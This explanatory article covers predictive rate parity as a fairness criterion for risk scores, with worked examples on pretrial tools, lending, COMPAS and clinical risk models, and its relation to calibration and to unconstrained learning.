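# Predictive rate parity as a fairness criterion for risk scores

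## Scores, outcomes and base rates

Predictive rate parity is a fairness criterion for risk scores, which lenders, courts and hospitals use to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, miss a court date or develop a disease. A score meets the criterion when people with the same score have the same rate of the predicted outcome, whatever group they belong to. Concern about fair prediction is older than machine learning. Psychometricians have studied since the 1960s whether educational tests fairly predict later performance at school or work, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues recount in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018). Much of the recent literature grew out of a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending.

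### From features to a decision

A score-based classifier uses a formula to turn features, the facts on file about a person, into a single number called the score. It then compares the score with a threshold to make a yes-or-no decision.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a simple example. US courts consult it when deciding whether and how to release people before trial. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the US pretrial-policy project APPR, the tool uses nine factors. Four of them count toward its score for failure to appear in court: a pending charge at the time of arrest, a prior conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years, and a missed hearing more than two years ago. Each factor adds points, and the total is converted to a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. Each locality sets its own policy for matching scores to release conditions, and the judge makes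 the final decision.

Credit scores work in much the same way but run in the opposite direction. The inputs include a person's payment history, unpaid debt and share of available credit in use. Most scores fall between 300 and 850, and a higher one usually makes a loan easier to get, according to *What is a credit score?* from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). For consistency, let a higher score S always mean that the predicted outcome is more likely. The decision D is 1 when S is at least the threshold t, and 0 otherwise. In practice, a judge can also set bail or order supervision, and a lender can change the interest rate, but the fairness literature usually reduces the decision to two options, as do the definitions below.

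A score need not be a probability. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of the body mass index, weight divided by the square of height, which formally counts as a score for diabetes risk. A cutoff at 30 makes it a classifier, though probably not a very accurate one. The PSA's scores of 1 to 6 are not probabilities either. Other scores are meant to be probabilities, and ideally each would equal the actual frequency of the outcome among people with the same features.

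Even that ideal score leaves any one person's outcome uncertain. In the model in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), the scoring procedure cannot distinguish between people with the same features, although some of them will have the outcome and others will not. A score of 0.7 can therefore be right when seven in ten of the people who receive it reoffend. The three who do not are no evidence against the score, which has to be checked against rates over many people.

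Choosing a threshold is separate from judging how good the score is. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the score is a true probability, the threshold that minimises expected loss is 1/2. In lending, a default loses far more than a repaid loan earns. Barocas and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that the loss is six times the gain. A loan with repayment probability p then has an expected return proportional to p − 6(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86. A lender with a different ratio of loss to gain would set a different threshold on the same score.

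### Outcomes, groups and base rates

The outcome, Y, equals 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it does not. In practice, Y depends on how the event is defined and recorded. For the PSA, failure to appear means that a person missed a hearing and the court issued a warrant or responded in a similar way. In a Federal Reserve dataset on credit scores that Barocas and colleagues analyse, bad performance means being at least 90 days late on an account, or having a new collection account or public-record item. The recorded outcome can differ greatly from the event of interest. Pretrial tools often use re-arrest as a stand-in for crime, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that if police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, that group will look more criminal in the data.

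The group label, G, records membership in a category such as race or sex. Analysts choose the categories, usually because they are legally or historically important. G need not be one of the features. A formula that never uses G can still produce very different scores for two groups, since the features it does use may differ between them.

The conditional probability P(Y=1 | S=0.5) is the probability that the outcome occurs given a score of 0.5. It equals the share of people with that score for whom Y is 1. P(Y=1 | S=0.5, G=A) is the same share among members of group A only.

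Most people get this kind of reasoning wrong, but they do better with whole-number counts than with probabilities. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of participants solved such problems when given probabilities and 24% when given counts. The examples below therefore give numbers of people before percentages.

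A group's base rate, sometimes called prevalence, is P(Y=1 | G=g), the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs, whatever their scores. Base rates often differ between groups. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, studied 4,570 cases in which a person was released before trial on a personal recognisance bond, a promise to return to court. The person failed to appear in 1,215 of the 2,876 cases involving Native American people (42%) and in 403 of the 1,454 involving white people (28%).

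Those base rates describe only the cases in that sample. The county had processed 20,326 eligible cases, but the analysis excluded most of them. For instance, 8,320 were still open, and in another 2,956 the court had set bail and the researchers could not tell whether the person had paid it and been released. Base rates also leave out the reasons for an outcome, so a missed hearing counts the same whether the person fled or had no way of getting to court.

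### The four cells and the rates read from them

Each person falls into one of four cells, depending on the decision D and the outcome Y. The table of the four counts is called the confusion matrix.

| | Y = 1 (outcome occurs) | Y = 0 (outcome does not occur) |
|---|---|---|
| D = 1 (positive decision) | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| D = 0 (negative decision) | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

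"Positive" here means only that the variable equals 1, not that the outcome is good. Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion. In lending, let Y = 1 stand for repaying a loan and D = 1 for granting it. A false positive is then someone who gets the loan and defaults, and a false negative is someone who is refused but would have repaid. In pretrial detention, let Y = 1 stand for re-arrest and D = 1 for detention. A false positive is then someone who is jailed but would not have been re-arrested, and a false negative is someone who is released and re-arrested before trial. A loan applicant would therefore object to a false negative, while a defendant would object to a false positive.

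The same score, predicting the same event, may lead to a burden or a benefit, depending on the system that uses it. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a high-risk label can bring a stricter penalty in one system and extra support in another.

Part of the matrix usually can't be observed, either. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot fill in the bottom row directly. With detention, the top row is missing, because a court never learns whether the people it jailed would have been re-arrested if released. Any figure for the missing row rests on an assumption or an estimate.

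Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, avoid that difficulty with an invented lender for whom every outcome is known. The orange group has 60 members, of whom 40 would repay. The blue group has 40 members, of whom 20 would. The lender's model predicts repayment for 36 orange members, 28 of them correctly, and for 12 blue members, 8 of them correctly. Treating each prediction of repayment as a positive decision, the counts are:

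| | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 28 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Blue | 8 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

Five rates come from these counts, and each is a conditional probability with its own denominator.

| Rate | Definition | From the counts | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | P(Y=1 \| D=1) | TP / (TP + FP) | 28/36 = 0.78 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| False omission rate (FOR) | P(Y=1 \| D=0) | FN / (FN + TN) | 12/24 = 0.50 | 12/28 = 0.43 |
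| True positive rate (TPR) | P(D=1 \| Y=1) | TP / (TP + FN) | 28/40 = 0.70 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | P(D=1 \| Y=0) | FP / (FP + TN) | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Selection rate | P(D=1) | (TP + FP) / everyone | 36/60 = 0.60 | 12/40 = 0.30 |

(The paper's running text attaches the two false positive rates to the wrong groups. Its counts lead to the values above.)

For a lender, PPV is the share of accepted applicants who repay, and the false omission rate is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. The true and false positive rates measure how often people with a given outcome are accepted. The true positive rate, for example, is the share of people who would repay who got a loan. Mitchell and colleagues associate the first pair with the decision-maker, who knows the prediction but not yet the outcome, and the second with the people being evaluated, who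 can fairly demand the same treatment as others with the same outcome. The selection rate is the share of all applicants who are accepted, regardless of outcome.

PPV and the true positive rate are the easiest to mix up because they share a numerator. In the blue group, the 8 true positives are two thirds of the 12 loans (PPV) and two fifths of the 20 people who would repay (the true positive rate). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly defines the false positive rate as wrong positive predictions divided by all positive predictions, which is 1 − PPV. For the orange group, that definition gives 8/36, or 0.22, instead of 8/20, or 0.40. Several disputes about fairness are about which of these quantities should be equal across groups, so the denominator is worth checking every time.

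### A two-group example

The lender's model outputs only yes or no, so this section uses a different example, with two groups of 1,000 people and a score that can be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. In both groups, the outcome rate at each score equals the score. For example, 500 members of group A score 0.2, and the outcome occurs for 100 of them.

| Score | Group A: people | Group A: with the outcome | Group B: people | Group B: with the outcome |
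|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 500 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 410 | 1,000 | 590 |

A group's base rate is the average of its outcome rates at the three scores, each weighted by the share of the group at that score:

P(Y=1 | G=g) = Σₛ P(S=s | G=g) × P(Y=1 | S=s, G=g)

The base rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.41 for group A and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.59 for group B. Both groups have the same outcome rate at each score, so the whole difference in base rates comes from how the groups are distributed across the scores.

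### Whether a score means the same thing in each group

In Pennington County, white people with the lowest failure-to-appear score, 1, missed court in about 16% of cases, and the rate rose with the score to about 47% at 6. Among Native American people, the rate fell from about 57% at a score of 1 to about 40% at 6. Some of this decline may come from record-keeping, because the county's system could log a missed hearing or a new arrest for a case but not both, so an arrest might hide a missed hearing. That would not easily explain the gap between the groups at a score of 1, which roughly 200 Native American cases and 270 white cases received. Zottola and colleagues recommended that the county stop using these scores to set release conditions.

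A judge who saw only a 1 on the file would have had good reason to want to know the person's race before deciding how to interpret the score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score goes with different outcome rates in two groups, a decision-maker has a reason to treat people with that score differently according to group. They ask that scores "mean what they claim to mean" within each group. DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, likewise want a model's output to have the same interpretation regardless of group, particularly where people read the scores themselves or where a score can directly give someone access to an opportunity. Predictive rate parity turns that demand into a condition that anyone with the scores, outcomes and group labels can check, namely that a given score goes with the same outcome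 rate in each group.

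## What predictive rate parity requires

For each group g, let f_g(s) = P(Y=1 | S=s, G=g) be the outcome rate among its members who score s. These rates, taken over all values of s, form the group's outcome curve. Predictive rate parity requires every group to have the same curve. With two groups, A and B, that means

f_A(s) = f_B(s) for every score s.

The shared curve can have any shape, so a score on a scale from 1 to 6 can meet the condition just as a probability can. Calibration within groups is stricter because it also requires the outcome rate at each score to equal the score. Predictive rate parity also does not limit how many members of each group receive each score. It holds exactly in the two-group example above, although a far larger share of group B scores 0.8.

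### Equal curves and conditional independence

Many papers instead require that Y and G be independent given S, written Y ⊥ G | S. This means that once you know a person's score, learning their group doesn't help you predict the outcome any better. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is equivalent to requiring equal curves.

If Y and G are conditionally independent given S, then P(Y=1 | S=s, G=g) = P(Y=1 | S=s) for every group with members at s. The right-hand side does not depend on g, so the groups' curves coincide.

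Now start from equal curves, and let c(s) be their common value. The overall outcome rate at s is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the people with that score:

P(Y=1 | S=s) = Σ_g P(G=g | S=s) × f_g(s) = c(s) × Σ_g P(G=g | S=s) = c(s)

Each group's rate therefore equals the overall rate. Y is otherwise 0, with rate 1 − c(s) in every group. So the distribution of Y at that score is the same in every group, which means Y is independent of group conditional on the score.

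In the two-group example, 700 people score 0.8, and the outcome occurs for 560 of them, or 80%. The rate is also 80% within group A (160 of 200) and within group B (400 of 500). Group and outcome are therefore independent among people with this score, so group B makes up 71% of them whether we count everyone (500 of 700), only those with the outcome (400 of 560) or only those without it (100 of 140). Across all scores, group and outcome are not independent, since group B makes up 59% of the people with the outcome and 41% of those without it.

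When scores are continuous, any exact value has probability zero, so a rate "at s" is not well defined. DiCiccio and colleagues therefore require the curves to be equal "almost surely", meaning that they may differ only on a set of scores that has probability zero.

### From test bias to risk scores

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and federally funded universities, and the tests they used soon came under scrutiny. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the first quantitative measure of test bias to T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service. Cleary's *Test Bias* (1966) used a regression line, the straight line that best predicts a result such as college grades from test scores. It defines a test as biased for a group if one line for all students consistently predicts grades that are too high or too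 low for members of that group.

Cleary applied this definition to the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), using samples of Black and white students from three integrated colleges. At the two eastern colleges, the groups' regression lines did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, the lines differed significantly, and the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that larger studies later found the same overprediction, and add that grades may be more biased than the test.

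Two groups can have the same regression line but different outcomes at the same score, because a straight line can miss bends in the real relationship and describes only the average grade at each score. Hutchinson and Mitchell treat Cleary's criterion as equivalent to the modern one when scores and outcomes have a joint normal distribution. The averages then lie on a straight line, but the spread of grades around it must also be the same in each group for the two criteria to be equivalent.

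In 1971, Richard Darlington restated Cleary's criterion in terms of correlations. In the present notation, the test is fair when

ρ_GS = ρ_GY / ρ_SY,

where ρ_GS is the correlation between group and score, and so on. This is the same as saying that group and outcome have no remaining correlation after one adjusts for the score. The formula has an odd consequence. Suppose group and outcome have a correlation of 0.2. A test that correlates 0.8 with the outcome must then correlate 0.25 with group, while a weaker test that correlates 0.4 with the outcome must correlate 0.5 with group. Below 0.2, no test can pass, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. A weak test says little about the outcome, so group membership would still add information unless the score already reflected group strongly. The criterion therefore does not reward a test for being unrelated to group.

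Other researchers in the 1970s used probabilities instead of regression lines. Einhorn and Bass compared the groups' chances of success at the cutoff score, which tests for predictive rate parity at that score alone. This research largely stopped after 1976, partly because there was no clear way to choose among the competing definitions.

In October 2016, during the dispute over COMPAS, Chouldechova took the condition from psychometrics and applied it to COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, for Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. In the February 2017 version of the paper, Chouldechova checked how many of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants reoffended within two years. At each score, the two groups' rates were approximately equal, even though the overall rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

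### One condition with several names

The condition is now usually called *sufficiency* in technical writing, meaning that the score is sufficient without adding the person's group, which would not improve the prediction. Chouldechova called it "test fairness" in 2016 and "calibration" in 2017. Garg and colleagues also use "calibration", and report that Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalised odds, called the condition "matching conditional frequencies".

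The term "predictive parity" causes the most confusion. It usually means that the groups have equal positive predictive values at some threshold, a condition better called PPV parity. That condition pools everyone above the threshold, and a score can have predictive rate parity without it. Chouldechova's 2016 version stated that predictive rate parity implied PPV parity, and the 2017 version corrected this. DiCiccio and colleagues called the comparison at each score "predictive rate parity" in their 2022 draft and "predictive parity" in the version published in 2023. Readers therefore have to check whether a paper that uses "predictive parity" compares the groups at each score or pools everyone above a threshold.

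"Conditional use accuracy equality", a term in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), applies to decisions and requires each kind of prediction to be right equally often in each group. For a yes-or-no decision, that means equal PPV and an equal false omission rate. This is predictive rate parity with D in place of S, since D is a score with two values. The outcome rate is PPV at D = 1 and the false omission rate at D = 0. The invented lender with orange and blue applicants meets neither condition.

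| Name | Used by | What must be equal across groups | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Hutchinson and Mitchell | Outcome rate at every value of the score or decision | Predictive rate parity |
| Test fairness | Chouldechova, 2016 | Outcome rate at every score | Predictive rate parity |
| Calibration | Chouldechova, 2017; Garg and colleagues | Outcome rate at every score | Predictive rate parity |
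| Predictive parity | Chouldechova, 2017; Garg and colleagues | PPV | PPV parity |
| Predictive parity | DiCiccio and colleagues, 2023 | Outcome rate at every score | Predictive rate parity |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* | PPV and false omission rate | Predictive rate parity of the decision |

Specialists slip too. In one place, Hutchinson and Mitchell list "sufficiency" among the names for equalised odds.

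### The argument from equal treatment

The main argument for the criterion is Kleinberg and colleagues' point about a decision-maker's incentives. The lender in the earlier example loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Suppose that 90% of group A applicants and 80% of group B applicants with the same score would repay. The expected return on a loan is then proportional to 0.9 − 6 × 0.1 = 0.3 for group A and 0.8 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.4 for group B. A lender that knows both score and group makes the most money by accepting the group A applicants and refusing the group B applicants, although their scores are identical.

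The problem remains if the lender is forbidden to use group membership. If the two groups are equally common at that score, 85% of the applicants would repay, and the expected return is 0.85 − 6 × 0.15 = −0.05. The lender then refuses everyone with that score, including the members of group A to whom it could have lent at a profit. Predictive rate parity avoids this conflict because knowing an applicant's group would not change the lender's estimate of the probability of repayment.

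Robert Guion, who studied employment tests, described a similar ideal in 1966. He considered discrimination unfair when people with equal probabilities of success on the job had unequal probabilities of being hired. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that nobody can observe an individual's probability of success. Predictive rate parity instead uses the success rate among people with the same score, which can be observed.

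A scoring formula that does not use group as an input can still create an incentive to treat groups differently. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people with identical features have the same chance of the outcome in either group, but the scoring rule may give people with different features the same score. Suppose people whose chance is 0.2 and people whose chance is 0.6 receive the same score. If those with the 0.2 chance make up 80% of group A's members at that score and 20% of group B's, the outcome rates at that score are 0.28 in group A and 0.52 in group B.

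The argument is limited because a yes-or-no decision-maker has a reason to treat the groups differently only when the threshold falls between their outcome rates. For example, if 30% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, a lender with a threshold above 40% refuses both. A lender that can vary the interest rate, however, has a reason to respond to any difference in repayment rates.

The argument also assumes that the decision-maker knows nothing relevant beyond score and group. Suppose that, at a score of 0.5, half of each group's members have steady jobs. In group A, 60% of those with steady jobs and 40% of the rest repay, while in group B the figures are 80% and 20%. Both groups have a 50% repayment rate, so parity holds at this score, but a lender who also sees employment records has a reason to consider group again. Chouldechova notes that one can check the criterion among people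 who share other features, which would reveal the difference here.

### Groups with no scores in common

Suppose a lender gives every man a score below 1/2 and every woman a score above it. No man and woman share a score, so there are no two rates to compare at any score, and the condition holds vacuously whatever the repayment rates are. The "almost surely" version also holds, because a group's outcome curve has no fixed value at scores that none of its members receive. One can fill those gaps with the other group's values and make the curves agree.

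DiCiccio and colleagues give an extreme example of what can go wrong when groups share no scores. Everyone in one group scores 0, with an average outcome of 0.8 for the group, while everyone in the other scores 1, with an average outcome of 0.6. If the outcome is repayment, a lender that approves scores above 1/2 will lend only to the group that repays less often. The example is contrived, but groups can also end up with no shared scores in ordinary work, when scores are recalibrated separately for each group.

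Their remedy is to add an ordering condition. Informally, when members of different groups have different scores, the higher score must go with the higher outcome rate:

f_g(s) > f_h(s′) whenever s > s′ and g ≠ h.

The formal version is slightly weaker. If we draw one person at random from each group and find the outcome rate for each person's score and group, the probability that the person with the lower score has the higher rate must be zero. This excludes the example above, where it happens in every draw.

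The ordering condition also matters when the groups share scores. Suppose that in both groups the rate of missed court dates was lower at a score of 6 than at a score of 1, as it was among Native American people in Pennington County. The two groups' curves could still coincide, so the score could satisfy the basic definition while ranking people backwards. It would fail the ordering condition, because people with a 6 in one group would have a lower rate than people with a 1 in the other.

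Predictive rate parity still permits some cases that look unfair. The formal version doesn't allow a group with a lower repayment rate to get higher scores, but it does allow groups with the same rate to get different scores. A lender could therefore score all men 0.1 and all women 0.9 even if 70% of each group repaid. The strict inequality in the informal version rules this out, but allows the same scores if 69% of men and 70% of women repaid. Neither version limits how much scores may exaggerate a small difference. Calibration within groups would, because it would require scores of 0.69 for men and 0.70 for women.

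### More groups and more outcomes

The definition applies to any number of groups, and all of their curves must coincide. A score can meet this requirement for one choice of groups but not another. Chouldechova cites early studies of COMPAS and the PCRA, a federal risk tool, that found predictive bias by gender but not by race.

Checking race and gender separately can also miss differences between their combinations. Suppose 100 people from each combination score 0.5, and the outcome occurs for 70 of the Black women, 30 of the Black men, 30 of the white women and 70 of the white men. The rate is 50% for each race and each gender, but the rates for Black women and Black men differ by 40 percentage points. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) addresses this by treating every combination as its own group. Some of these groups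 may be too small for reliable estimates.

When Y can take more than two values, conditional independence (Y ⊥ G | S) is a stronger requirement than equal averages at each score. DiCiccio and colleagues define their criterion by the average of Y, where Y may be an amount of money. If, at some score, half of group A's borrowers repay $100 and half repay nothing, while all of group B's borrowers repay $50, both groups average $50 but their distributions differ.

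For outcomes that fall into categories, Grazioso and colleagues propose a measure that starts from the predicted category instead of a score. Let D now stand for that category. Their "multi-class predictive parity" requires

P(Y=k | D=k, G=g) to be the same in every group, for each category k.

With two categories, this amounts to equal PPV and an equal false omission rate, so it matches predictive rate parity for the decision. With three, it is weaker because it compares only how often each prediction is right. Suppose a model predicts that certain students will graduate, and 70% of them do in each group. In group A the other 30% drop out, while in group B they are still enrolled. The measure is the same for both groups, even though the outcome depends on group among students with the same prediction.

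Grazioso and colleagues summarise a model by the largest gap between any two groups across all categories. They compared this with the common shortcut of choosing one category and lumping the rest together as "other". Their dataset covered students who had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated. They grouped the students by gender and international status and averaged the results over ten test samples. The largest gap was 0.63, while the shortcut, applied to the same predictions, gave 0.38 for dropping out, 0.53 for enrolment and 0.33 for graduation. The largest of several noisy gaps tends to be an overestimate, especially when groups are small, so 0.63 may exaggerate the true disparity.

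Grazioso and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts are an unreliable basis for fairness audits. For this measure, though, much of the discrepancy is arithmetic. Lumping the other categories together does not change P(Y=k | D=k), so within each test sample an auditor could get their number by computing all three shortcut gaps and keeping the largest. The main risk is checking only one category. Both methods also ignore which outcome occurs when a prediction is wrong, so distinguishing students who drop out from those who stay enrolled requires comparing the rates of every outcome for each prediction.

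## How it relates to calibration

A score is calibrated overall when P(Y=1 | S=s) = s for every s, so the outcome occurs for half of all people who score 0.5. Calibration within groups requires this equality to hold in each group, while predictive rate parity requires only that the outcome rate at each score s be the same across groups, even if that rate differs from s.

### Three scores of 0.5

Suppose that 100 members of each group score 0.5. The table shows how many of them have the outcome under three different scoring rules.

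| | Group A | Group B | Both groups | Calibrated overall? | Parity? | Calibrated within groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 40 | 60 | 100 of 200 | Yes | No | No |
| Rule 2 | 30 | 30 | 60 of 200 | No | Yes | No |
| Rule 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under rule 1, the score is too high for group A and too low for group B, and the errors cancel because the groups are equally large. An auditor who checked only the overall rate would find nothing wrong. But if group B made up three quarters of those who score 0.5, the overall rate would be 55%, and the score would no longer be calibrated overall.

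Under rule 2, anyone who takes 0.5 as a probability overestimates the risk by 20 percentage points in both groups. Rule 3 has all three properties. Parity and overall calibration together always imply calibration within groups, because parity makes each group's rate equal to the overall rate, and overall calibration makes that rate equal to the score.

### Parity is calibration up to a relabelling

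Calibration within groups implies parity. If f_g(s) = s in every group, then f_A(s) and f_B(s) are both s, so they are equal.

The converse fails, as rule 2 shows, but a simple relabelling repairs it. Let c(s) be the outcome rate that all groups share at score s, and replace each score by that rate, so that the new score is T = c(S). The people with T = t are those whose old score satisfies c(s) = t. Their outcome rate in group g is an average over those old scores:

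P(Y=1 | T=t, G=g) = Σ P(S=s | T=t, G=g) × f_g(s), summed over every s with c(s) = t.

Parity means that f_g(s) = c(s), and c(s) = t for every score in the sum. The weights add up to 1, so the average is also t. The new score is therefore calibrated within groups.

For rule 2, the relabelling changes 0.5 to 0.3. The same conversion applies to everyone, so nobody needs to know a person's group to use it. No single conversion can repair rule 1, because one number cannot equal both 40% and 60%. Rule 1 needs group recalibration, which uses a separate conversion for each group.

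If the outcome rate c rises with the score, relabelling each score with its outcome rate keeps everyone in the same order, and any threshold on the old score has an equivalent on the new score, T. If c falls anywhere, relabelling changes some people's order. T always satisfies the ordering condition that DiCiccio and colleagues add to the definition of predictive rate parity, because a higher T means a higher outcome rate in every group.

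Because the two properties are so similar, some researchers use calibration to measure parity. In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) treat calibration as the most intuitive way to achieve parity, partly because people find calibrated scores easier to interpret and compare. They measure violations of parity by the calibration error of the worst-off group. By that measure, rule 2 would have an error of 20 points, although the rule satisfies parity exactly.

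### Why ordinary training tends towards parity

Training a model usually means choosing the formula with the lowest average loss on past cases, often the square loss, (S − Y)². If the outcome rate among some people is p and they all score q, their expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Under rule 1, the expected loss in both group A and group B is 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25. Scoring the groups 0.4 and 0.6 instead would reduce it to 0.24. So if the features distinguish the groups, training only to reduce loss tends to remove the violation, even without a fairness constraint.

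Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turned this into a bound. Their benchmark is b(x, g) = P(Y=1 | X=x, G=g), the outcome rate among people with features x in group g. Let L(S) be the expected loss of the score and L* that of the benchmark. The difference, L(S) − L*, is the excess risk. The bound is

E | P(Y=1 | S) − P(Y=1 | S, G) | ≤ 4 √((L(S) − L*) / κ).

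The left-hand side is the parity gap, which is the average absolute difference between the overall outcome rate at a person's score and the rate at that score in their own group. The same bound holds for the calibration gap, E | S − P(Y=1 | S, G) |.

The theorem makes three assumptions about the loss:

- It is a Bregman divergence, a type of loss for which predicting the true rate minimises the expected loss.
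- It is at least κ times the squared error, for some κ > 0.
- The benchmark is a critical point of the expected loss, so small changes to its predictions bring no first-order improvement.

The square loss qualifies with κ = 1, and so does the logistic loss, the other common choice for yes-or-no outcomes. The theorem applies regardless of how the score was produced. Under rule 1, if the features provide no further information about the outcome, the excess risk is 0.01 and the bound is 0.4, while the actual gap is 0.1.

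For the square loss, the excess risk L(S) − L* equals E[(S − b)²], the average squared distance between the score and the benchmark. A group's outcome rate at score s is the average of b among its members with that score, so its distance from s is at most the average distance between b and s among those members. An average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, so the calibration gap is at most √(L(S) − L*). The parity gap is at most the sum of two such gaps, one between the score and the overall rate and one between the score and the group's rate, so it is at most 2√(L(S) − L*). The theorem's factor of 4 is therefore larger than necessary for the square loss.

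Because the bound depends on the square root of the excess risk, a very small excess risk can still allow a much larger gap. For example, an excess risk of 0.0001 allows an average gap of 0.04. No general bound can improve on the square root, because Liu and colleagues constructed a family of problems in which the excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training cases, while the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A small gap also does not imply a small excess risk. A formula that gives everyone their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated within groups but gives no other information about them.

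Liu and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with no fairness constraint to two well-known datasets. One records whether 48,842 people earn more than $50,000 a year, and the other records whether 7,214 people arrested in Broward County reoffended within two years. The scores were fairly close to calibrated for several kinds of group at once, including groups defined by arbitrary combinations of features, even when the regression did not use the group label.

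Hsu and colleagues compared nearly 400 variations of model and method on ten datasets and found parity difficult to achieve without group data. However, when they considered accuracy and calibration together, a plain model built from decision trees often did better than neural networks with fairness corrections. This agrees with the theory, in which fitting the data more closely matters more than adding a fairness constraint.

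### When low loss gives no comfort

For the square loss, the excess risk splits into three parts:

1. how far the trained formula falls short of the best formula of its type
2. how far that best formula falls short of the best possible use of the features
3. E[Var(b(X, G) | X)], the variation in outcome rates between groups among people with the same features.

More data reduces the first part, and a more flexible type of model reduces the second. Neither affects the third, which is zero only if group adds no information about the outcome beyond the features. Suppose rule 1 describes 200 people with identical features, half from each group, and the groups' outcome rates are 0.4 and 0.6. The best score that doesn't use group is 0.5 for all of them, so the third part is 0.01.

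Including the group label among the features removes the third part. Any set of features that identifies the group also removes it, so a formula can come close to parity without using the label.

Small groups are a separate problem, because the loss is an average over everyone. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population, its members all score 0.2 too low, and everyone else's score is exactly right. The excess risk is only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004. Liu and colleagues give a separate bound for the gap within a single group:

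gap in group g ≤ 2 √((L(S) − L*) / (κ × P(G=g))).

Here it is 0.4, which rules out very little. They also show that in the worst case the gap shrinks no faster than 1/√(pn), where p is the group's share of the population. Since pn is the expected number of group members in the training data, halving the gap can take four times as many of them, however much data there is on everyone else.

### Removing race from clinical scores

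If race predicts an outcome beyond a risk tool's other inputs, removing it should worsen calibration within groups. US medicine offers a large test of this prediction. According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race.

The reasons for removing race from risk scores mostly concern harm and justification. For years, a race-based calculation of kidney function delayed Black patients' access to transplants, as The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) recounts. A 2007 calculator rated the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean 15–18% lower for Black and Hispanic women than for white women, with no clear biological basis, according to the review *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025). The developers of PREVENT, the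 American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular risk, left race out because readers might take it to imply genetic or biological determinism. They offered an optional index of deprivation by zip code instead, as *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) explains.

Breast cancer shows how much calibration can suffer. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, refitted a US model without race and ethnicity, using data on 931,186 women. These are the results for women screened every year:

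| | Observed one-year rate | Average prediction with race | Average prediction without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.083% | 0.083% | 0.051% |
| Asian women | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.039% |
| Hispanic women | 0.041% | 0.041% | 0.040% |
| White women | 0.040% | 0.040% | 0.044% |

The model without race predicted 39% too few advanced cancers among Black women and 28% too many among Asian women. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the share whom the model placed in its two highest risk categories fell from 75.3% to 47.5%. A common measure of overall accuracy, the chance that a woman with advanced cancer had a higher score than a woman without it, fell only slightly, from 0.682 to 0.677.

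The perfect match in the column with race is not strong evidence for that model, because the researchers checked calibration on the same data they used to fit it. A logistic regression with a separate term for each racial group will almost automatically match each group's average on that data. The figures are also averages, so they cannot show whether the groups have equal outcome rates at each score. Still, the model without race gave Asian and Hispanic women nearly the same average score although their cancer rates differed noticeably, so a single relabelling of its scores is unlikely to repair it.

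Kerlikowske and colleagues argue for keeping race as a predictor because it directs extra screening to more of the Black women who will develop advanced cancer. They acknowledge that it also flags more Black women who will not, and that extra screening leads to false alarms and unnecessary biopsies. They also cite a colon cancer study in which race made up for differences in the quality of the data on key predictors. Group membership can therefore add information simply because a clinic's records are worse for some patients than for others.

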